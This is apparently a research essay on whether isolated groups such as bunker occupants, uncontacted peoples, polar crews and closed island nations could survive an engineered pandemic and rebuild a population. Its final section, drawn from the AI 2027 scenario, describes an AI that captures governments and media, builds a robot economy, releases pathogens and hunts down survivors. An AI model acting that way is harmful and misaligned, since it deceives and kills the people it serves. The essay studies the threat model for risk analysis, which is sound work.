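People who go into bunkers and countries that close their borders isolate themselves deliberately, and can prepare filters, supplies and medical tests that most isolated groups lack. But they usually act only after a warning, and if the warning comes late, they may shut the infection in with them.

### Private and public bunkers

There seems to be no reliable count of private bunkers, and the most detailed figures are more than a decade old. Beckstead reports that Radius Engineering, an American manufacturer, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC. The company estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to one. It advertised shelters that would protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years, including from biological weapons. Its competitor Vivos had about 25,000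 applications in 2012 for 6,000 planned places, and had finished one shelter, in Indiana. Vivos planned to stock a year of food and frozen sperm and eggs. These are the sellers' own claims, and they don't show how many people are inside at any time. Owners mostly keep such shelters for emergencies, so most are probably empty on an ordinary day.

Public shelters have room for far more people than all the uncontacted groups, which total perhaps 10,000. Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers could hold its whole population, with four and a half months of food and basic fuel, according to Beckstead's sources. *The Four Pillars* (2025) is a plan for defence against engineered pathogens by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who heads biosecurity at the American funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He writes that Swiss and Finnish shelters can also keep out biological agents and could cover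 about 0.2% of the world's people, or around 16 million.

How many of these places would help depends on when people went in. Radius's figures work out at about nine people per shelter. Suppose they all go in on the same day after a warning, and infected people are scattered among them at random. If 0.1% of the population is already infected, about 1,090 of the 1,100 shelters will close with nobody infected inside. If 10% is infected, about 430 will. At 50%, about two will, and at 90% there is about one chance in a million that even one shelter is free of infection. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because families tend to catch diseases together, which leaves more groups uninfected.

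A large communal bunker does worse. With 1,000 people inside, the chance that nobody has brought the infection in is 37% if 0.1% of the population has it, and about one in 23,000 if 1% does. The managers could improve these odds by keeping arrivals apart in small groups until the silent period ended, if they knew how long it lasted and had enough separate rooms.

Air filters would not change any of these figures, because people bring the infection in with them. Against a disease that spreads only from person to person, a remote cabin with a year of food would protect people about as well as an expensive bunker.

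Early detection would make a much bigger difference. Snyder-Beattie wants health agencies to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the agencies would have to notice the pathogen by the time about 0.1% of people had been infected. He thinks a first version of this detection system could be running by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year. In the example above, detection that early would leave nearly all of the shelters usable.

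### Refuges with people already inside

A permanently occupied refuge doesn't need advance warning of a pandemic. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) argued that a refuge's value depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster will leave either a large part of humanity alive or nobody, and a refuge will seldom matter. If people differ a lot, the number of survivors might be close to the minimum the species needs, and a small protected group could then determine whether humanity survives. Hanson assumed a minimum of 100 people living near one another. Since so few people can't run an industrial economy, he suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and giving them the tools they already use.

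Beckstead also reviews related proposals by others. Jason Matheny wrote in 2007 that he knew of no self-sufficient, permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of extinction threats, and nobody appears to have opened one since. Karim Jebari (2014) applied the engineering idea of a safety barrier, which separates the parts of a system so that one failure can't destroy all of it. He proposed isolated underground refuges with a permanent staff, partly to protect against unforeseen disasters.

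In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) considered refuges that would not depend on the Earth's surface at all. The occupants would make food by chemical synthesis instead of farming. An underground refuge would also have to get rid of its waste heat, and Baum and colleagues suggest using networks of pipes and choosing sites near running groundwater or in ice. This is much more than people would need to outlast a disease that dies out with its human hosts, but it would be useful against a pathogen that stayed in the soil for decades.

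Permanent staff still have to come from outside. If the whole crew changes every *T* days and the release comes at a random point in that cycle, the chance that no change falls within a silent period of *S* days is 1 − *S*/*T*, as long as *T* is longer than *S*. With a silent period of 60 days, that chance is about 84% for a crew that changes once a year, 33% for one that changes every 90 days and zero for one that changes monthly. The refuge could house each new crew separately for several months before letting it take over, but it would then have to pay two crews for much of the year.

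Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. He argues that a refuge is worth building only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when survivors elsewhere could not. Most of the disasters he considers would either destroy the refuge too or leave so many people alive outside that it would hardly matter. He sees a pandemic engineered to kill everyone as a possible exception, but even then he thinks it would be extremely hard to leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. He notes that the disease would also have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

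Survival International's newer count of 196 uncontacted groups strengthens this argument if the disease spreads by ordinary travel. The count is less reassuring if the attacker also targets remote communities, because a refuge with a sealed door and its own food might then survive when a forest village did not. Beckstead sees the most promise in combining isolation with organisation. Scattered survivors of a pandemic might struggle to find one another, whereas people in a refuge would already have food, tools and useful skills in one place. That is mainly an argument about rebuilding civilisation, and a refuge that failed to rebuild it could still keep the species alive.

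### Cheap filtered shelters

Interest in shelters revived after the warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024. If such bacteria lived in soil and dust, people would need clean air indoors for as long as the danger lasted. Snyder-Beattie hopes to provide it by converting ordinary houses and offices. He wants a guidebook or AI assistant that would enable a randomly chosen group of people to convert a building within two weeks and cut the pathogens in its air by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He thinks the research would cost perhaps $5–10 million a year.

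The basic method is to blow filtered air into a building until the pressure inside is slightly higher than outside. Air then flows out through the cracks instead of in. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-efficiency filter, and that people might be able to make the filters from household insulation. He said the plan works on paper but still needs to be tested.

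Laboratory figures can mislead. Researchers in the 1940s found that glycol vapour, a chemical used in stage fog, could cut airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks the reduction in a real building would be only about 30-fold, because incoming fresh air carries the vapour away.

*A Mirror Bio Shelter Might Cost as Little as $10,000* describes a more protective design, a plastic bubble that takes in air through several filters in a row. *Last Line of Defense*, an earlier post on the same kind of shelter, says with moderate confidence that it could reach 14 logs, which means letting in one particle in 100 trillion. A standard high-efficiency filter lets through at most about one in 3,300 of the particles that are hardest to catch, so four in a row would reach about that level if no air leaked around them. Filters in a row at Los Alamos have reached 13 logs in experiments,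 but filter tests don't account for leaks through doors and torn seams, or for dust that people carry in on their boots.

Whether people would need 14 logs of protection or could manage with four depends on how many mirror bacteria it takes to kill someone, which nobody knows. If outdoor air held 1,000 of them per cubic metre, someone who breathed 10 cubic metres a day would inhale 10,000 a day outdoors. With four logs of protection, they would inhale one a day, and with 14, one about every 27 million years.

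There is better evidence for pressurised shelters in general than for home-made ones. NIST, the US standards agency, finds that sealing and pressurising a building can protect people quite well from an outdoor release if the filters work. The National Academies describe a building where one protected zone had its own air system, which supplied about 560 cubic metres of filtered air a minute and had to maintain the pressure in strong winds. Ordinary houses would need more work. *Surviving Mirror Life*, whose author has sealed leaks in about 2,000 buildings in the north-eastern United States, explains that inspectors in many places already use a fan to measure how much air leaks through a house. Owners could therefore check their homes in advance, although the usual test sucks air out and a shelter would have to blow it in.

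Besides clean air, the occupants would soon need food, water and electricity, and some of them would have to go out in respirators to provide these. Snyder-Beattie sees shelter as a way to gain time for drugs or vaccines, and *Last Line of Defense* puts preventing mirror life ahead of sheltering from it. Cheap shelters could protect millions of people who would never buy a bunker, but most of those people would seal their homes only after a public warning. A silent infection could therefore defeat nearly all of these shelters by spreading before the warning came.

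### Ranking island nations

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for countries that could rebuild a technological society after a pandemic destroyed the others. According to the University of Otago, they scored 20 island nations on their population, location, resources and society. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it uses, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The researchers left out places with fewer than 250,000 people because they thought a larger population would be more likely to restart civilisation. This excluded Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha, although a few hundred islanders might be enough to prevent extinction for a time.

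In 2021 Boyd and Wilson updated the ranking with data from the first nine months of COVID-19, and the same three countries looked most promising. But a high score did not guarantee few deaths. Baum and Adams list recorded deaths in the ten highest-rated island nations up to 18 January 2022. New Zealand had about one per 100,000 people, Australia 11 and Iceland 12, while Trinidad and Tobago had 228, not far below the 255 in the United States.

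### What it would cost to close New Zealand

In a 2017 study, Boyd and colleagues used a spreadsheet model of two pandemics to examine when it would be worth closing New Zealand's borders completely. The first pandemic resembles the 1918 influenza with half its death rate and kills 12,400 New Zealanders, or 0.275% of the population. The second kills ten times as many. For each, they compared the monetary value of the lost lives, illness and medical care with that of the tourism and trade the country would lose by closing its borders. They valued saving a person in their late twenties, for example, at about NZ$1.1 million.

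| Border closed for 26 weeks | Milder pandemic | Deadlier pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Closure works and trade continues | gain of NZ$11.0 billion | gain of NZ$117.2 billion |
| Closure works but all trade stops | loss of NZ$52.5 billion | gain of NZ$53.7 billion |
| Closure fails and prevents only 10% of cases | loss of NZ$3.7 billion | gain of NZ$6.9 billion |

Even with no trade, closing the border is clearly worthwhile against a disease that kills 2.75% of the population. The case would be overwhelming for a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected. The model assumes that trade recovers within about three months of reopening, which would be very unlikely if most of New Zealand's customers had died. But the country would then lose that trade whether or not it had closed its border.

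Closing borders in time is the harder problem. Boyd and colleagues did not estimate the chance of success, but they warn that even a well-organised island government should assume a relatively high chance of acting too late or of the closure failing. They cite the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the virus was already spreading in one Australian state by the time scientists first identified it in North America.

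A silent pathogen would make this much worse. In the years the study covers, New Zealand had about 151,000 foreign visitors on an average day. If one in 10,000 carried an infection, about 15 carriers would be in the country. In the simple model of random transmission, with each case infecting two others on average, the chance that none of the 15 starts an epidemic is about one in 33,000. A small shelter can escape infection by luck, but a country with millions of people and regular flights almost certainly can't, so it has to close before the first cases arrive or find the infected people afterwards.

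### Western Australia and China

Baum and Adams argue that a refuge doesn't have to be an island, citing two places that kept COVID-19 rare for most of the pandemic's first two years. One of them, Western Australia, closed its border even to other Australians. On 18 January 2022 it had 49 recorded cases per 100,000 people, against 8,011 in New South Wales. Baum and Adams chose that date to bring out the contrast. The rest of Australia had relaxed its border rules a few weeks earlier, and Omicron was spreading. Before then, most of the country had been a fairly successful refuge. Western Australia also kept up its mining exports and was the only state whose economy grew in 2019–20.

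China had the first known outbreak and has land borders with 14 countries, yet it recorded only nine cases per 100,000 people by the same date. Baum and Adams also give a statistical estimate of about 1,358 per 100,000, which is still much lower than in most large countries. China succeeded by finding and stopping outbreaks. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, for example, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents.

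Neither Western Australia nor China kept the virus out for good. Cases in Western Australia began to rise in February 2022 after the state slightly loosened its border rules, and it reopened in March, when most of its people were vaccinated. In Shanghai that spring, a strict lockdown against Omicron caused food shortages. China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, and most of its people caught the virus within about two months. Baum and Adams suggested in a postscript written in April 2022 that an open refuge might not work against anything as infectious as Omicron.

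These cases are strong evidence that a large, trading society can keep out a contagious virus for a long time once it knows about it. COVID-19 was fairly hard to keep out in one respect, because people can spread it before they feel ill. Baum and Adams point out that a deadlier disease might be easier to exclude, because people would accept stricter rules and governments would be less tempted to reopen. But if it got in, it could kill the guards, doctors and power workers that the closure depended on.

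There is very little evidence on whether closed borders would stop a silent pathogen. Neither China nor Western Australia was isolated before the pandemic, and both acted only after doctors had noticed sick people and scientists had identified the virus. Officials could then test travellers and trace contacts. If one in 10,000 Western Australians had carried an unknown infection on the day the border closed, about 270 people would have been spreading it inside the state with nobody looking for them.

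### No country is safe from everything

In *No Place to Hide?* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on how well different places might withstand global catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and the loss of electrical grids. They counted how often the literature named each country as resilient, and added countries that seemed to have the resilience factors it described. Australia ranked highest, but they found no place resilient to every kind of catastrophe.

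Their review supports the preference for islands more strongly than the two cases from Baum and Adams would suggest. During COVID-19, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 194 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 167 excess deaths per 100,000. Richer and better-governed places may have been more likely to choose that strategy, so the border rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

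Australia's lead also partly reflects who has done the research. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and Boyd is one of their co-authors. They suggest that Uruguay, for example, has many of the same advantages but much less attention from researchers.

Isolation helps a country keep a disease out but leaves it far from help when something else fails. If a sufficiently deadly pandemic killed workers elsewhere or made them stop going to work, even a country with no infections would lose its imports. Jehn and colleagues think Australia and New Zealand would struggle without foreign medicine, fuel and fertiliser. But they define resilience as keeping a society's important functions going, which is a much higher standard than keeping some of its people alive. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry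 but grow plenty of food, and Jehn and colleagues think people there could maintain traditional ways of life even after a global catastrophe.

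## How few survivors could rebuild a population?

The groups that might escape an engineered pandemic range from a dozen people at a polar station to several million in a country that closed its borders in time. For the species to continue, at least one group has to keep having enough children to replace the people who die. Estimates of how many people that takes run from about a hundred to tens of thousands.

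### A minimum for how long?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of lasting for a given time. The biologist Mark Shaffer, who set out the idea in 1981, used a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. He chose both numbers "tentatively and arbitrarily", according to *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011). Other researchers have more often used a 95% chance over 50 to 100 years.

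If the risk is the same every year, a population that just meets Shaffer's standard has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any given year. A population with exactly a 95% chance of lasting a century has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying out each year, and only a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A group of survivors could therefore be large enough to last several generations but too small to give the species a good chance of surviving in the long term.

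Researchers usually estimate the minimum by simulation. They give a computer model the species' birth and death rates, add bad years and disasters, and run it many times with different starting sizes to find the smallest population that survives often enough. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected such estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. The median was 4,169 individuals, and 3,876 for mammals alone. A human generation, the average age of parents when their children are born, is about 27 years according to *Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026), so 40 generations would be nearly 1,100 years.

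The same three researchers had got much lower numbers a year earlier from population counts of 1,198 species. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (2006) reported a median minimum viable population of 1,377 for a 90% chance of lasting a century. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the population counts gave a median of only 1,181 even for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations.

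Traill and colleagues later recommended at least 5,000 adults as a target for any species. Flather and colleagues found no support for this in the data or the theory. Nine estimates of the smallest viable grizzly bear population ranged from 395 to 44,259, even after adjustment to the same standard. Estimates for the mountain gorilla, a much closer relative of ours, ranged from 630 to 11,919. When Flather and colleagues kept only the fairly stable populations among the 1,198, the median estimate fell from 1,181 to 355. Passenger pigeons died out even though North America once had between three and five billion of them. The Puerto Rican parrot population has grown in recent decades with fewer than a hundred adults.

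A reply, *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), conceded that the minimum varies a lot between species but argued that ignoring it would be imprudent. Flather and colleagues answered in *A general target for MVPs* that the 5,000 figure was still unsupported. Their argument seems stronger. But they also suspect that most species need several populations totalling thousands of individuals to last, so their criticism is no reason to think a few hundred people would be plenty.

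### How fast a small group loses genetic diversity

In a small population, some variants of each gene fail to reach the next generation by chance. This reduces genetic diversity, which is the chance that two randomly picked copies of a gene are different. Geneticists measure how quickly diversity is lost with the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, the size stays constant, half the people are women, and everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent.

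An idealised population of *N*ₑ people has 2*N*ₑ copies of each gene. Any two copies in the next generation have a 1/(2*N*ₑ) chance of coming from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Each generation therefore loses 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its diversity, and the share left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*

If the effective population size (*N*ₑ) is 50, the population loses 1% of its remaining genetic diversity each generation, and about 90% is left after ten generations, or 270 years. If *N*ₑ is 10, it loses 5% each generation, and about 60% is left after the same period. If *N*ₑ is 500, 99% is left.

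These figures assume that the population never grows. If a group with an *N*ₑ of 10 doubled every generation, it would keep about 90% of its diversity after ten generations, as much as a group that stayed at 50. Most of the loss happens while numbers are low, so a few founders with large families and plenty of land may do better than a larger group that can't expand.

The effective size is usually well below the headcount, because some people are too young or old to have children and some have many more children than others. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) cites a review of more than 200 species in which the effective size averaged about 35% of the headcount. At that ratio, an effective size of 50 requires about 140 people, and an effective size of 500 requires about 1,400.

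Under the 50/500 rule, a long-standing guideline in conservation, an effective population size (*N*ₑ) of 50 is supposed to protect a population from inbreeding depression in the short term, and 500 to preserve its ability to adapt in the long term. Inbreeding depression is the loss of health and fertility that occurs when related parents both pass the same harmful variant to their children. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argue in *Genetics in conservation management* (2014) that both numbers are too low. They recommend at least 100, to keep the loss of fitness over five generations to 10% or less, and at least 1,000 for the long term. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* treats this proposed doubling as a matter of debate.

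A group below these thresholds could still survive. Flather and colleagues point out that 50 and 500 are goals for keeping a population genetically diverse and have little direct connection with its risk of extinction. Inbreeding makes some children ill or infertile, but a population can still grow if the others have enough children.

The formula also doesn't measure the loss of rare variants. Two survivors would keep 75% of a population's diversity by the measure above, but together they could carry at most four variants of any one gene. Allendorf and colleagues give the example of 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins, in which researchers found 45 variants of a single immune gene. A variant that makes up 1% of the copies of a gene has a 37% chance of being absent from 50 randomly chosen founders, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from 500. Some rare variants help people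 resist disease, so descendants of a very small group might be less able to resist later infections.

### Starships, first settlers and castaways

Some of the most detailed calculations for humans are about spacecraft whose crews would live and die on the way to another star. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi used a simulation to calculate in 2018 that 98 people could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years. That is close to the minimum for a crew that keeps almost perfectly to strict rules about who may have children together and how many. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people in 2014, for a voyage of only about five generations. He included a generous safety margin so that the descendants would arrive in good health even if a disaster killed many of them on the way. Survivors of a pandemic would probably be unable to keep to such strict rules or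 choose how many people to start with.

Corey Bradshaw and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 1,300 to 1,550 people had to arrive in the first settlement of Australia and New Guinea, then a single landmass, to keep the risk of near-extinction below about 10%. They could have come all at once or in groups of at least 130 over 700 to 900 years. This is one of the more useful comparisons because the model covers people who live off the land without outside help. But those settlers already knew how to hunt and gather, and they had no abandoned shops or tools to use.

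Researchers have also used the DNA of living people to estimate how many people founded a population. Hanson based his proposed minimum of 100 people for a refuge on two such studies, which he took to show that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. But the Polynesian study, by Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues (1998), estimated that the founders of New Zealand's Māori population included about 70 women, so the founders presumably numbered well over 100. In 2005, Whyte, Marshall and Chambers estimated that there were 170 to 230 women among the founders.

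The populations of Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha grew from far fewer people. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* landed on Pitcairn with a group of Polynesians. There were fewer than thirty people in all, about a dozen of them women. Within ten years all but one of the men had died, most of them murdered. But the women had many children, and about 35 people were living there when an American ship called in 1808. By 1856 there were 193, and they all moved to Norfolk Island for fear that Pitcairn could not support them. Tristan da Cunha's population descends mainly from about fifteen people who settled there in the 19th century. Asthma is unusually common among the islanders, probably because several of the founders had it, but the community has lasted for two centuries.

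| Case | Number of people | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Starship (Marin and Beluffi) | 98 | crew for 6,300 years, with controlled breeding |
| Starship (Smith) | 14,000–44,000 | crew for five generations, with a margin for disaster |
| Australia and New Guinea | 1,300–1,550 | arrivals needed for a low risk of near-extinction |
| New Zealand | 70 or about 200 women | actual founders, estimated from DNA |
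| Pitcairn | fewer than 30 | actual founders |
| Tristan da Cunha | about 15 | actual founders with descendants on the island |

The founding groups in the last three rows all succeeded. Communities that died out left no descendants for geneticists to sample, so these cases can't show how often groups of that size fail. An earlier Polynesian settlement on Pitcairn lasted for centuries but failed, and the mutineers found stone tools and carved figures there but no people. Visitors also brought new settlers, goods and marriage partners to both islands in the 19th century. The cases are good evidence that a group of thirty can grow quickly on fertile land, but not that it probably would.

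### Other ways for a small group to die out

A group of ten can die out through bad luck even if its members are healthy and genetically diverse. Suppose there are 3 births and 2.5 deaths a year for every 100 people. In a simple model in which each birth and death is independent, the chance that a group of *N* people eventually dies out is (2.5/3)^*N*. That is about 16% for ten people and about one in 9,000 for fifty. If deaths outnumber births, a group of any size eventually dies out.

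Even a large group of survivors could die out by chance. In older models of a population confined to a refuge, survival is certain if the refuge exceeds a critical size. Escudero, Buceta and colleagues, in *Extinction in population dynamics*, added random births and deaths to such a model and found that no finite refuge guaranteed survival. Their model organisms reproduce by splitting in two, so the result illustrates the principle but can't be used to set the size of a human refuge.

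Real deaths are often correlated. In 1885 fifteen of Tristan da Cunha's men set out in a boat to meet a passing ship and drowned, leaving only four adult men on the island, some of them old. Many of the widows and their families later emigrated, and by 1891 the population had fallen from 106 to 59. If a community lost its boat crew after a global pandemic, the widows would have nowhere to go and no visitors would come to replace the fishermen. Losing the men's skills might harm the community more than losing their genes.

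The number of births depends mainly on how many women are young enough to have children and want to. Pitcairn's population grew fast in the early 1800s, but it is now small and elderly and could have only a handful of births. The number of women in the next generation also depends on chance. If ten children are born, there is about a 5% chance that two or fewer are girls.

Food supply also limits population growth. A group that can feed only 60 people will stay at 60, and will keep losing genetic diversity and remain vulnerable to chance misfortunes. If a pathogen persisted outdoors, even a large sheltered group might be unable to farm enough land to support a larger population.

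### Rodriguez's 800,000 survivors

In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. In the worst of her three catastrophes, nuclear and biological weapons together kill 99.99% of people and leave 800,000 alive. About as many would survive a pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them, but Rodriguez's survivors also have to cope with ruined infrastructure and several years of colder weather.

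She took the minimum viable population to be between 100 and 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes. She considered this range cautious because a smaller population wouldn't inevitably go extinct. One of her examples is Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million and descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly even though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. This example is good evidence about genetics but much weaker evidence about survival after a collapse, because the founders lived among millions of other people, with markets and farms around them.

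Rodriguez thinks that food and other supplies would give survivors time to learn how to farm, fish and hunt. Even if the catastrophe destroyed 55% of stocks, as she assumes, the scarcest goods would in theory last 800,000 people at least 50 years, so they would spoil long before they ran out. She expects usable supplies to last from several years to several decades. Many survivors would also already know how to grow food. She estimates that one to two billion people live by subsistence farming, so if one in ten thousand of them survived, there would be 100,000 to 200,000 subsistence farmers.

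The survivors might be too scattered to find partners. If they were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Bands of 100 would have to search one about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks roads, rivers, abandoned cities, signal fires and perhaps radios would bring many of them together within a generation. Her calculation ignores mountains and oceans and assumes people want to meet. She acknowledges that they might avoid one another for years out of fear of disease or violence, but doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

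She then calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Like the earlier calculation for 200 isolated communities, hers treats each group's fate as independent of the others'.

| How the 800,000 are divided | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | about 1 in 5,000 |
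| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez concluded that extinction was "fairly unlikely" in this case. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damaged infrastructure or a colder climate.

That assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, as Rodriguez recognises. If there were a 5% chance that a single cause, such as the return of the original pathogen, wiped out every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also calls the work a first step, and she spent only about an hour on several of the main questions in this case.

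In the comments, one reader also objected that a minimum viable population should allow for disasters and bad luck as well as genetics, and that the people have to be in one group. That would make 100 to 1,000 too low as a general threshold. Another thought that survivors might live by scavenging for so long that they never learned to farm, while armed gangs fought over what was left. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, did not expect extinction but thought its probability was "non-negligible". Other readers found her too pessimistic, at least about the milder catastrophes, because far fewer people would share the best farmland, livestock and equipment.

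Isolation might protect uncontacted peoples, who number perhaps 10,000, and several thousand submariners at sea, Antarctic winter staff and residents of a few remote islands. If the pathogen killed everyone else, the number of survivors would be near the bottom of the range in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes the more likely outcome. But she was picturing people who survived at random and had to start again among strangers, and an intact community probably has much better chances.

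### Five thousand people together or apart

Suppose that 5,000 people survive, either all in and around a single town or in a hundred groups of 50 that never meet. If the effective size (*N*ₑ) is about a third of the headcount, the town has an *N*ₑ of about 1,700 and loses 0.3% of its genetic diversity in ten generations, while each isolated group has an *N*ₑ of about 17 and loses about 26%.

People in the small groups would have trouble finding partners long before that. In a group of 50 spread evenly across ages up to 70, about 11 people would be between 20 and 35. A young woman might have five or six men her own age to choose from, and some would be her brothers and cousins. A group that size is also unlikely to include a doctor, and one bad harvest or capsized boat could end it.

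The town has a different weakness, because one flood, war or epidemic could kill everyone in it. Suppose it has a 90% chance of lasting for a few centuries. A hundred independent groups would give the species the same 90% chance if each had a 2.3% chance. If each had a 5% chance, the probability that at least one lasted would be 99.4%. But if each had only a 0.1% chance, that probability would be less than 10%. Splitting up is therefore safer only if the groups are large enough to have a reasonable chance alone. Even then, the only survivors may be a single group of 50, which would still be in danger.

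Occasional contact gives groups most of the advantages of both living apart and living together. Different groups lose different genetic variants, so if they meet again later, their children recover much of the diversity each had lost. A common rule of thumb in genetics is that one newcomer per generation who has children is enough to stop two populations from becoming very different genetically. Visits would also spread skills and seeds, and help a group that had lost its young men or women recover. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil may already benefit in this way from meeting other uncontacted peoples.

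But contact between groups can also spread the disease. Groups that stayed apart for a year or two, until the pathogen had died out, would lose almost no genetic diversity, since a human generation is 27 years. They would lose much more if they never learned that it was safe to meet, or learned it only after they had no boats left.

### From a submarine to a closed country

For a submarine crew with ten women among its 155 people, genetics would be a smaller problem than it seems. Allendorf and colleagues give a formula for the effective size when there are *N*_f women and *N*_m men:

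*N*ₑ ≈ 4*N*_f*N*_m/(*N*_f + *N*_m)

For ten women and 145 men, this comes to about 37, if every man is equally likely to become a father. If each woman had children with only one man, there would be ten fathers and *N*ₑ would be 20, so the next generation would lose 2.5% of the crew's genetic diversity. Pitcairn's population grew from about the same number of women. But Pitcairn's men killed one another, partly over women, when they outnumbered the women only slightly, and the submarine would have more than fourteen men for every woman. A crew like this has some chance of leaving descendants, but not a reliable one.

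A polar station would be worse off. If four of its 14 people were women and they formed four couples, *N*ₑ would be 8 and the first generation would lose about 6% of the diversity. Their grandchildren would find few partners who weren't their cousins. Antarctica's 1,000 winter staff would do much better together, but they have no way to gather in one place. If a quarter of them were women, the formula would give an *N*ₑ of 750.

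An island community of 250, about the size of Tristan da Cunha's, has a much better starting point because it has roughly equal numbers of men and women, people of all ages, and its own food. With an *N*ₑ of about 80, it would keep about 94% of its genetic diversity over ten generations even without growing. The islanders are already related to one another, though, so they would start with less diversity than 250 strangers. They could probably last for several generations, but over centuries a storm, an epidemic or the loss of a few boats could wipe them out. Their long-term chances depend on settling other land once it is safe. If the population grew by 2% a year, it would reach 4,000 in about 140 years, but Tristan alone has too little farmland for that many people.

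A closed country would have enough people to rebuild a population. Vanuatu, for example, has more than 300,000 people on dozens of islands, many times the highest estimate of how many people a starship would need to found a lasting population. If the disease stayed out but famine and untreated illness later killed 99% of Vanuatu's people, about 3,000 would be left. That is roughly twice the modelled number of people who first settled Australia and New Guinea.

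## Could an AI hunt down the people a pathogen missed?

Vanuatu or a few remote islands could carry on the species if disease were the only danger. A pathogen can't harm a community it never reaches, even one that is easy to find. But an attacker can search for the people the pathogen missed. Pitcairn is on nautical charts, and a country of 300,000 people can't hide by closing its border, even if that keeps out infected travellers.

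Isolation protects people from a pursuer only if they are also hard to find or would take too much effort to reach, or if the pursuer loses interest. Submarine crews and some uncontacted groups are hard to find, but most islands and Antarctic stations are only far away. Human attackers might not survive their own pandemic long enough to search for the people it missed, but an AI that ran its own machines could keep searching.

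### What the AI already has in *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, preparations for the attack take two and a half years. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones in America and China make a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think such an economy could double in about a year by itself, and faster while it trades with people. They point out that a car factory today makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. If robot output doubled every year, the factories would make roughly 30 million more robots before the pathogen's release in mid-2030.

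If 10,000 people survived the pathogens, diverting one robot in a thousand from other work would give the AI three for each survivor. Turchin and Green's suggestion that small remote groups might not be worth pursuing is therefore weak in this scenario, though it may be reasonable for an AI with fewer machines.

The weapons also exist before the attack. America and China arm against each other on the advice of their AIs, and by 2029 they have insect-sized drones that can kill soldiers unnoticed. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's print edition adds weapons against the other side's submarines. When the two AIs merge into Consensus-1, no rival remains. Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media so thoroughly that it easily gets permission to build where people live.

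Many remote places are also no longer isolated by then. The robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and over the next three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. An Antarctic station that nobody could reach in the winter of 2026 might have robots working nearby four years later.

The killing of survivors doesn't depend equally on all of this:

| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Its part in the story | Does the follow-up killing need it? |
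|---|---|---|
| An economy that runs without people | keeps power and repairs going after the attack | yes |
| Tens of millions of robots | build factories and spread across the planet | some robots, but perhaps far fewer |
| No rival AI | leaves nobody able to protect people | yes, unless the rival is too weak to interfere |
| Captured governments and media | prevent alarm and resistance during the build-up | mainly before the pathogens are released |
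| Insect-sized drones | come from the arms race | no, since other machines could do the same |

An economy that runs without people is the hardest requirement to meet, because it has to work just when nearly everyone who maintains the existing economy has died. If it failed, the AI might lose its power supply before it found the last survivors.

### What RAND's researchers concluded

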